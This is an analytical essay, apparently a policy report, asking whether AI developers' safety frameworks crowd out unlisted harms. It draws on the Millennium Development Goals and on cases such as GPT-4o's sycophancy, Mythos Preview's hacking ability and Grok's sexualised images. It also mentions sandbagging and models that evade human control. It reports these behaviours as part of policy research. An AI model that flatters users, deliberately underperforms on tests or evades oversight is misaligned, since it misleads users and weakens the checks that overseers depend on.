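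Reproductive health is one of the project's clearest examples. Governments at a 1994 UN conference in Cairo agreed on a broad programme of sexual and reproductive health and rights. The MDGs replaced this with a goal on maternal health, judged mainly by how many women died from pregnancy-related causes. Yamin and Boulanger found that attention shifted to a narrow set of medical measures, such as having a skilled attendant at births. A woman who wanted contraception, or protection from a violent husband, had a much weaker claim under the new goal than under the Cairo programme. The UN later added some of what was missing, but Fukuda-Parr and colleagues argue that such additions were overshadowed by goals whose meaning was already fixed.

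It is hard to tell how much of this the list caused. Reproductive rights were politically controversial, and in 2001 the US government again barred foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion from receiving its family planning aid. Such opposition could have kept reproductive health off the list and also directly reduced its funding. In that case reproductive health would have struggled even without the MDGs, although its supporters could have appealed to the Cairo programme without competition from a more prominent list.

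The project found that inequality was almost entirely missing from the goals. Most targets used national averages, which a government can improve by helping the people who are easiest to reach. Some targets also became easier when UN officials adapted them from earlier agreements. The water target changed from access for everyone to access for some of those without it. For hunger, governments had agreed in 1996 to halve the *number* of hungry people, but the MDG was to halve the *proportion*. If a country's population grows by a third, halving the proportion reduces the number by only a third. Several of the case studies found that progress on schooling, child survival and water was uneven and continued to leave out the poorest, but these studies do not show that the poorest would have done better without the goals.

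Education is one of the few areas where a case study can be compared with statistics. Unterhalter found that the primary school goal sidelined much of Education for All, a 1990 international programme that also covered early childhood, adult literacy, secondary schooling and teaching quality. But the enrolment data show no clear slowdown at the higher levels. Both findings can be true, because parents and local governments can keep filling secondary schools after ministers and aid officials stop discussing them at international meetings. Dropping off the international agenda probably does more harm to services that depend on it for money. Adult literacy classes might be one such service, but nobody has studied them the way Bisbee and colleagues studied secondary schools.

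Some subjects on the list gained very little. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call them "poor cousins". Their examples include hunger and employment, which were targets under the first goal but were overshadowed by income poverty. Rich countries' aid for growing food crops fell from an average of $161 million a year in 1995–2000 to $101 million in 2001–06. It rose to $245 million in 2007–11, but the project's researchers attribute the rise to the 2008 food crisis rather than to the MDGs.

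Case studies like these can show how an agenda changed, including the order of events, who lobbied for a target and whether officials dropped an earlier promise, none of which appears in enrolment data. But they are poor evidence of how much would have happened anyway. The researchers also undertook the studies because they worried that numerical goals distort priorities, and they judged the results by the standards of human rights and human development. They concluded that every goal they studied diverted attention from other important objectives, even the goals that had made little difference to political support or funding. A target could divert attention without attracting any money if it replaced a broad idea with a narrow one. But since the researchers found diversion in every case, even where the goal had little influence, it is fair to wonder what a case without diversion would have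 looked like.

### When a gain for one cause becomes a loss for another

These cases suggest that the goals did some harm but did not set back everything they left out. The schooling data suggest that unlisted levels of education lost ground relative to listed ones, but not that they declined in absolute terms. The best evidence of absolute losses comes from health, but most of the services that appear to have lost were themselves on the list. Reproductive health and inequality lost prominence in international policy, but nobody has measured how much worse off this left the people affected.

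The losses in health depended heavily on whether the growing programme used resources that money could not quickly replace. Immunisation suffered most where there were few health workers, and seems to have recovered, or never suffered, where donors helped to enlarge the workforce. A bigger budget helps little in the short run if it takes years to train a nurse. For AI companies, this makes a shortage of specialists a more precise worry than a general shortage of money. A company can buy more computing power within months, but it may have only a handful of people who know how to study, for example, how a chatbot affects someone in a mental health crisis. If the company moves those people to work on a new commitment for a listed risk, a bigger safety budget will not quickly replace them.

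Having a strong champion also seems to have mattered at least as much as being listed, as the contrast between HIV and hunger suggests. The leaders of several older UN agencies, including those for food, labour and education, at first paid little attention to the drafting of the MDGs because they thought their own conference agendas mattered more. So some of the difference between listed and unlisted subjects may come from how well their supporters organised, which would have affected their funding with or without a list.

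## Which risks AI companies' frameworks list, drop and leave out

The MDGs barely changed in fifteen years, so researchers could compare the same listed and unlisted services over the whole period. AI companies revise their lists far more often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. One company can list a harm that another leaves out, and a company can drop a harm from its list and then include it a year later in a different document.

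### What three leading developers list

The table below compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. OpenAI has separate columns for its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for legal purposes in May 2026. OpenAI has promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include the rewrite.

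| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None | Covered by the same two thresholds | Research only | Named, no tiers of its own |
| Cyberattacks | None | One threshold | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
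| Manipulation | None | One threshold, exploratory | None | Named, no tiers |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Models that evade or undermine human control | One threshold | One threshold | Research only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Unlawful discrimination at scale | None | None | None | None |
| Child sexual exploitation | None | None | None | None |

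"Research only" means that OpenAI studies the risk and is developing tests for it, but has set no threshold.

Companies that list the same risk can mean quite different things by it. OpenAI's lower threshold for automated AI research is a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could easily cross that threshold and fall well short of Anthropic's only one. To reach Anthropic's, its models would have to be able to replace its entire research staff for no more than five times the cost, or AI progress would have to double in speed, plausibly because of automation.

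The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, meaning a level of hacking ability at which the company says it will strengthen its safeguards. Cyberattacks are the only risk for which OpenAI has declared a model critical. Anthropic can still assess them in its Risk Reports, because the threats in its policy are only the minimum those reports must cover.

"None" in the table means that the company has set no threshold for that risk, though it may still work on it. OpenAI, for instance, has no threshold for nuclear weapons, but it builds safeguards against questions about making them and tests how well its models refuse. A list of thresholds therefore can't show crowding out on its own, because it doesn't cover staff or spending.

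The other companies' lists are similar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 frameworks for the French non-profit SaferAI and found that nine of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considers the research on them immature. Bengio and colleagues found that a minority of developers also list unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

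The consequences of listing a risk also differ between companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same 12 companies and finds conditions for halting development in eight of their policies, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Some developers have no list at all. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised to publish a framework and had not done so, and two others, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that never promised to.

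### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI could therefore, in principle, have held a model back because it was too persuasive.

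In April 2025 OpenAI cut its list of tracked risks from four to three and narrowed two of the remaining entries. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories. It kept only self-improvement from the old autonomy entry as a tracked risk and moved other parts, such as a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, to the research list. It also added research subjects, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The total number of named categories rose from four to eight, but fewer of them could delay a release on their own.

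OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without saying which criteria they failed. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because the research list is meant for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI must have doubted that persuasion could contribute to such harm, or thought that its other policies could deal with it better.

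OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three of those policies: the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave; its limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations. These may well do more against a propaganda campaign than a laboratory test would. But they regulate how a model behaves and how people use it, and do not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would keep a model from the public.

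Fortune found that the new framework divided AI safety experts. Some welcomed its clearer categories and its greater emphasis on threats such as models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, were worried.

Thirteen months later OpenAI put the subject back on a list, as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks in that document, but not yet for this one. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the document described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. But the legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers manipulation, and the Preparedness Framework does not.

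OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is about the closest thing the AI industry has to a test of what listing does, because the company listed the harm, dropped it, then partly restored it. A researcher who knew how many people at OpenAI worked on persuasion before and after April 2025 could compare that change with the one in staffing on cyberattacks, which stayed on the list throughout. Even then, a fall in work on persuasion wouldn't show that the change to the list caused it, since OpenAI might have dropped persuasion because its staff already thought it less urgent.

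### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind's first list of risks, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies. The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

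A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations the company has identified, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Even so, the company would need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing such a model to the public.

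OpenAI and Google DeepMind both seem to accept that manipulation does its damage fairly slowly. Under OpenAI's criteria, slowness counts against listing a harm. Google DeepMind listed manipulation anyway, but argues that the slower pace of harm, and society's ability to defend itself, count against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation. It still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for cyberattacks and biological weapons. So a company can recognise that some harms leave more time to respond without taking them off the list.

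Under Google DeepMind's rules, one company's omissions can weaken another's safeguards. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether rivals have already released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. If most developers have no threshold for manipulation, a highly persuasive model with few safeguards is more likely to be on the market already. Google DeepMind could then release a similar model more easily, even though its own list includes manipulation.

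In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. These could have covered a much wider range of harms, but so far the company has set them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, both of which were already on its list. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning these thresholds give but criticises the company for not explaining how significant harm from these weapons differs from severe harm.

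### Thresholds that bind less tightly

A company can keep a risk on its list but change what it promises to do about it. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026, it has separated what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it says it will keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also describes a stronger argument for safety that it thinks every leading developer should be able to make, and says it expects to meet that standard but can't guarantee it.

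Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem: if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than leaving in place promises the company would not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

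Stelling and colleagues report that Elon Musk's company xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but dropped them from the final version of August 2025. xAI's model Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI had also committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests.

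Weaker commitments, like vaguer goals, should cause less crowding out. But Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives outsiders regular chances to ask about the listed threats. Its list may therefore draw more attention than before, even though its promises have become more conditional.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent. They grouped the criteria into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and gave the four groups equal weight. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency.

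The scores for identifying risks are the most relevant here.

| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
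| Median | 18% | 16% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. A company that adopted every best practice found among the 12 would still score only 54 per cent. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and it borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risk for decades. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the 34 per cent does not apply to the current version.

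OpenAI scored highest on covering known risks, at 63 per cent. Google DeepMind came second, at 43 per cent, even though it was the only company to cover all four domains that the researchers looked for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI gained credit for dividing autonomy into specific parts, including sandbagging and self-replication. But those are research categories without thresholds, so OpenAI's score partly reflects risks that it has named and is still learning to test.

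The score's four domains do not include discrimination, child sexual exploitation or harm to users in distress, so a company could score well without mentioning any of them.

Companies did much worse at explaining what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on this. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues say that neither explains how the excluded risks fail to meet those criteria. Most of the 12 companies give outsiders no way to tell whether they ever compared the excluded harms with the listed ones.

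The 12 companies scored lowest on seeking unknown risks, where each got between 0 and 10 per cent. Full marks would require a commitment to open-ended testing, in which people look for new kinds of danger without a list. Amazon and G42 suggest that their red teams might come across new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the companies commits to a process designed to find them.

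These scores measure what companies have promised to do, so a company may be searching for new dangers and still score zero. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, for example, but Stelling and colleagues did not count such papers because they could not tell whether a company had kept up the practice. Outsiders cannot hold a company to work it has not promised, and managers can more easily cut that work when a test for a listed risk runs late.

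### What the laws add

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both name specific risks. The table compares the two lists.

| Risk | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named, if a model acts without meaningful human oversight | Named |
| Loss of control | Named, as a model evading its developer or user | Named |
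| Serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight, such as murder or extortion | Named | Not named separately |
| Manipulation | Not named | Named |

The laws mostly cover risks that companies had already chosen to list. OpenAI's list included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous models in 2023, well before SB 53 or the EU Code existed. But the laws do widen some companies' lists. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its own policy, yet SB 53 requires it to deal with catastrophic cyberattacks. OpenAI has also started covering manipulation again, in a document written to satisfy both laws. The Code is the most likely reason, since it includes manipulation and SB 53 does not.

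The Code may have influenced Google DeepMind as well, since the EU published it in July 2025, two months before the company added manipulation to its list. Flynn and colleagues credit the company's own research for the addition. The two explanations could both be true, because a company already studying manipulation would have found it easier to add once regulators expected it.

Neither law names discrimination, child sexual exploitation, self-harm or users' delusions as a separate risk, although the EU Code also tells companies to look for other risks. Other laws already cover some of these harms. Child sexual abuse material, for instance, is illegal almost everywhere, so a company has strong reasons to block it whether or not its safety framework covers it. Encouraging a user's delusions is a newer kind of harm, and the law on it is much less settled.

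SB 53 may also discourage companies from voluntarily adding risks to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Each extra promise gives a regulator one more thing to enforce. That fine is small for the largest developers, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it far more, so its lawyers will probably prefer a short list with flexible wording.

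The effect of a legal list on a company's work may depend on where the company puts the list. Google DeepMind keeps everything in one framework, where manipulation goes through the same release process as biological weapons. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and promises only not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

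## Whether AI harms were neglected because they were unlisted

The development goals give some idea of when a list crowds out what it omits, but AI companies differ from governments and aid donors in ways that could change the result.

### How companies differ from governments and donors

AI companies write their own risk lists, as donors wrote theirs in 1996. Some of the donors' shift toward basic schooling and health may have begun before they wrote their list, and an AI company is similarly apt to list risks it already works on. Listed risks would then get more effort even if listing had no effect. So if a company spends more on the risk of biological weapons than on users' emotional dependence, that is very weak evidence of crowding out.

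Companies' budgets are also growing fast. Evidence from health aid suggests that when budgets grow, work on an unlisted harm will often get a smaller share of the budget without losing staff, unless it depends on the same scarce specialists as work on listed harms.

Companies might address harms their frameworks leave off because customers can leave and injured people can sue. The schooling data gave little support to the idea that such pressure protects unlisted services, since less transparent states did slightly better at the unlisted levels. HIV/AIDS is a more useful precedent, because its campaigners won funding before the MDGs existed. A harm whose victims are visible and have organised supporters should attract resources whether or not a framework names it. But lawsuits and scandals follow an injury, while a framework's tests take place before release, so an unlisted harm may get plenty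 of attention only after people have been hurt.

If critics of short lists are right, companies will have failed to test for foreseeable harms that were not on their lists, and will have caught comparable listed risks earlier. Five recent cases allow a rough check of this prediction.

| Case | Foreseeable? | Tested before release? | Listed? | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
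| Hacking by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, extensively | Not in its main policy, but in a legal one | Restricted access, then built safeguards for later models |
| Hacking by OpenAI's Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two thresholds | Paused some work and expanded monitoring |
| Flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o | Yes | No specific test | No | Withdrew the update and promised new tests |
| Harm to ChatGPT users in distress | Yes | Self-harm yes, emotional reliance no | No | Added tests and consulted clinicians |
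| Sexualised images made with xAI's Grok | Yes | Unknown | No | Added restrictions after an outcry |

### Hacking, with and without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. With little human help, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work.

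The policy in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the system card came out. It covered the same four threats as the later version 3.4, so it had no threshold for cyberattacks. A footnote in the system card confirms that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

This can fairly be read as the policy failing to catch the most worrying ability of the company's most capable model, or as evidence that Anthropic didn't need a threshold to notice the danger and act on it. The second reading bears more directly on crowding out, because the ability was tested even though it had no threshold. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in one hacking benchmark on every attempt, which made the benchmark useless for tracking further progress. In another test it reproduced 83 per cent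 of 1,507 known flaws in real software, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Anthropic had anticipated this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which put cyber operations on a watch list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards and gave the discovery of new chains of software flaws as an example. The company promised to test for cyber abilities and to consider phased releases or tiers of access, which is close to what it did a year later. The watch list had been removed by version 3.1.

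Cyberattacks did appear on some lists, however. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, which uses tiers to assess cyber offence and other risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also reports that every member company has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This case is therefore weak evidence about harms that appear on no list.

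Anthropic kept working on the risk of cyberattacks without giving it a threshold in its main policy. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which it said had extra safeguards to block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The same month Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and still had none for cyberattacks. One possible reason is that the policy concentrates on the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may doubt that hacking alone would cause them.

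Cyberattacks have been on OpenAI's risk list since 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. In response, OpenAI planned as though each new model might reach its "high" threshold, so the threshold affected its work before any model had crossed it.

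In August 2026 the "critical" threshold became relevant to OpenAI's model Astra, as the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

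Both companies tested for hacking and limited access, so the threshold may have mattered mainly inside OpenAI. Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. OpenAI's critical threshold, by contrast, applies during development. But the threshold doesn't fully explain OpenAI's caution, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra may have been better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

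OpenAI's response also delayed other research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers had to check paused projects one by one before restarting them, and many were still waiting in mid-August. They moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, which suggests that some of it had stopped too. This is a small example of a listed risk delaying other safety work. It resembles the shortage of nurses more than a shortage of money, because the work depended on engineers who knew OpenAI's systems, and more money could not immediately fix the delay.

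### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a mild change in its manner could affect many conversations.

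OpenAI later acknowledged that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The people who tried the update by hand did not flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes the company admitting that it had no specific tests for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. Expert testers did report that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

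Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* also reports OpenAI's admission that its testing of general behaviour had been less robust and formal than its testing for the safety risks it tracked. This case gives critics their best evidence, because the company itself compares listed and unlisted problems. OpenAI had thresholds for tracked risks and a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff that, according to OpenAI, recommends what safeguards a release needs. For sycophancy it had the impressions of a few testers, which managers gave less weight than the data on what users liked.

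Still, weaker testing does not prove crowding out, because a biologist who checks whether a model can help make a virus would probably not have been studying flattery otherwise. The update's training is a more likely cause. OpenAI believes that feedback from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers, amplified the problem. This closely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks, though here the measured task was pleasing users and the unmeasured one was being honest with them. The harmful measure came from the product and had little to do with the risk list.

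OpenAI afterwards said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, as it did other safety risks, but it did not add sycophancy to its Preparedness Framework. A company can evidently choose to give an unlisted harm some of the weight of a listed one, although outsiders have less to check its conduct against.

### Users in distress

Later in 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025) links the suit to the parental controls and age prediction that OpenAI announced afterwards. The suit's claims are allegations, and they aren't evidence that the flattering update in particular harmed anyone.

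OpenAI's framework named neither self-harm nor other mental health crises. The company says it had long had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, but only in October 2025 did it add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and emergencies such as psychosis or mania, to the tests it would run on future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an updated model. OpenAI says this work cut unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 per cent.

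OpenAI's published scores for the old and new versions of GPT-5 show how far behind the newly tested topics were. Each score is the fraction of answers that other AI models judged not to break OpenAI's rules.

| Type of conversation | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |
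| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

Emotional reliance and mental health, the two subjects without standard tests, started with far lower scores than self-harm and improved greatly once OpenAI worked on them, as we would expect if companies neglect what they don't measure. But OpenAI created the test sets for both subjects specifically for this launch, so the staff improving the model may have been working toward those tests. The questions may also have been harder than the ones on self-harm, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

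Across ten other categories with both scores available, including the last three in the table, the average gain was about 0.05, and only extremism fell, by 0.008. If the work on mental health took people away from other harms, the loss was too small or too slow to appear in these scores two months later.

The lawsuit concerned self-harm, the subject OpenAI had tested for longest, so testing alone didn't protect everyone. OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. A test made up of short exchanges would miss this weakness, so adding self-harm to the framework would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also changed the test.

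By the end of the year, mental health had the attention of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His post advertising for a head of preparedness, the person responsible for the framework, mentioned it before hacking. OpenAI later developed summaries that help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. It has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Work on an unlisted harm could therefore help with listed ones, whereas Anthropic expects concentrating on a few listed risks to help with unlisted ones.

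### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's model Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothing or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

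This harm was foreseeable without an elaborate threat model. Apps for "undressing" people in photographs had existed for years, and xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual material in its own image and video tool since 2025. The framework xAI published in August 2025 had no threshold for such images. On the surface, this looks like the critics' best case, because an obvious harm with many identifiable victims was missing from the list.

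But a list can crowd out a harm only if work on the listed risks uses resources that the harm would otherwise have received. xAI was doing comparatively little about even the listed risks, as its release of Grok 4 had shown, and it added restrictions within a few weeks once the pressure became severe. Its decisions to sell sexual material and then to connect an image editor to a public social network explain the failure more directly than any shortage of safety staff. A threshold for this harm might have given somebody an occasion to object, but thresholds are of little use at a company that does not take its framework seriously.

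### Other explanations for the neglect

Commercial pressure explains the GPT-4o and Grok cases better than the lists do. Users liked being flattered, at least in a brief trial, and xAI treated permissiveness as a selling point. Commercial pressure explains the Mythos Preview case less well, since withholding a model reduces sales, though a company can also earn business customers' trust by being cautious. Commercial pressure and crowding out can also occur together, since a manager under pressure to launch may find it easier to skip a test that no published document requires.

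Some harms are hard to measure, which delays work on them. OpenAI was already working on better benchmarks for distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and it had them by October, about six months after the GPT-4o episode. If a company can build a usable test within months of deciding to, difficulty is a poor excuse for not having built one earlier. Nor was sycophancy too obscure to study, since Anthropic studies it in its alignment research despite setting no threshold for it. Difficulty better explains the neglect of harms such as a slow, national loss of trust, for which nobody has built a convincing test.

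Weak law probably explains part of the contrast between hacking and emotional reliance. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice names emotional reliance as a separate risk. The law may also have influenced which outside tests Mythos Preview received. Anthropic had external groups test the model mainly for the four risks that the EU Code names: cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so the outside testing seems to match the legal list better than the company's. Even so, strong law is not enough, since laws against sexual images of children did not stop Grok's users from making sexualised ones.

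The remaining possibility is that the lists reflect companies' priorities rather than create them. Anthropic's work on hacking supports this, because the company put a great deal of effort into a risk for which its main policy had no threshold. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour also supports it. In both cases, the company was already concerned about the harm and decided separately whether to write it into its framework.

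A risk list can start by reflecting a company's priorities and then keep them in place after circumstances change. OpenAI first chose its tracked risks in 2023. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were confiding in ChatGPT, but the company's most formal testing still covered risks chosen for a different situation. I expect lists do the most harm by making a company slow to take up new problems. The cases fit that explanation better than the idea that lists steadily draw staff away from unlisted work. OpenAI was late to develop formal tests for flattery and emotional reliance, but it quickly found people to build them once the harm was public.

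### What is known about how safety effort is divided

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not publish how many people work on each risk or how much they spend on it, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of staff or spending goes to an unlisted harm, let alone whether a list has changed that share. Counting a company's research papers on each subject would help a little, but much of the daily work of testing models and blocking misuse never becomes a paper.

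The Mythos Preview system card allows a crude substitute, because its table of contents shows how many of its about 245 pages each subject gets.

| Subject | Threshold in Anthropic's policy? | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | 13 |
| Autonomy and automated research | Yes | 14 |
| Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended | Partly, through the threshold for models that undermine human control | 91 |
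| Cyberattacks | No | 7 |
| The model's own possible welfare | No | 39 |
| Child safety, self-harm and eating disorders | No | 2 |
| Political and social bias | No | 2 |

Anthropic's card gives model welfare three times as much space as chemical and biological weapons, so a threshold did not determine how much Anthropic reported. Model welfare is on no company's list of severe risks, and Anthropic included it because people there think it matters. Harms to ordinary users get very little space. Anthropic explains that tests for these harms are less relevant to a model that few people can use, so a card for a public model would be a fairer guide. Page counts are also a poor measure of work, because one page on biological weapons may describe an expensive trial with specialists, while a long section on the model's conversations may be cheap to produce. They leave out a separate technical post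 on cyberattacks, too.

There is better evidence that a framework can cause one kind of work to displace another, though in this case both kinds addressed listed risks. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because, according to the change log in version 3.1, the schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) adds that the most recent round had still finished three days late, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

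This is an example of the multitask problem. Running the tests on time was easier to check than improving them, so teams focused more on meeting the deadline. If a deadline can displace better work on the same risk, it could presumably displace work on a harm that has no deadline. Anthropic noticed the problem and corrected it after about a year. Companies' freedom to rewrite their own lists lets them fix requirements that waste effort, though some people worry that it also lets them weaken their promises.

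### How a study could settle the question

A researcher would need monthly records from several companies of the staff time, money and computing power spent on each harm, starting at least a year before a list changed. Suitable changes include OpenAI's removal of persuasion, Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation, and Anthropic's removal of its cyber watch list in its February 2026 rewrite.

The researcher would first check whether staff began leaving persuasion work well before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. If they did, the new list probably just recorded an earlier decision. If both happened in the same month, interviews and internal emails could help.

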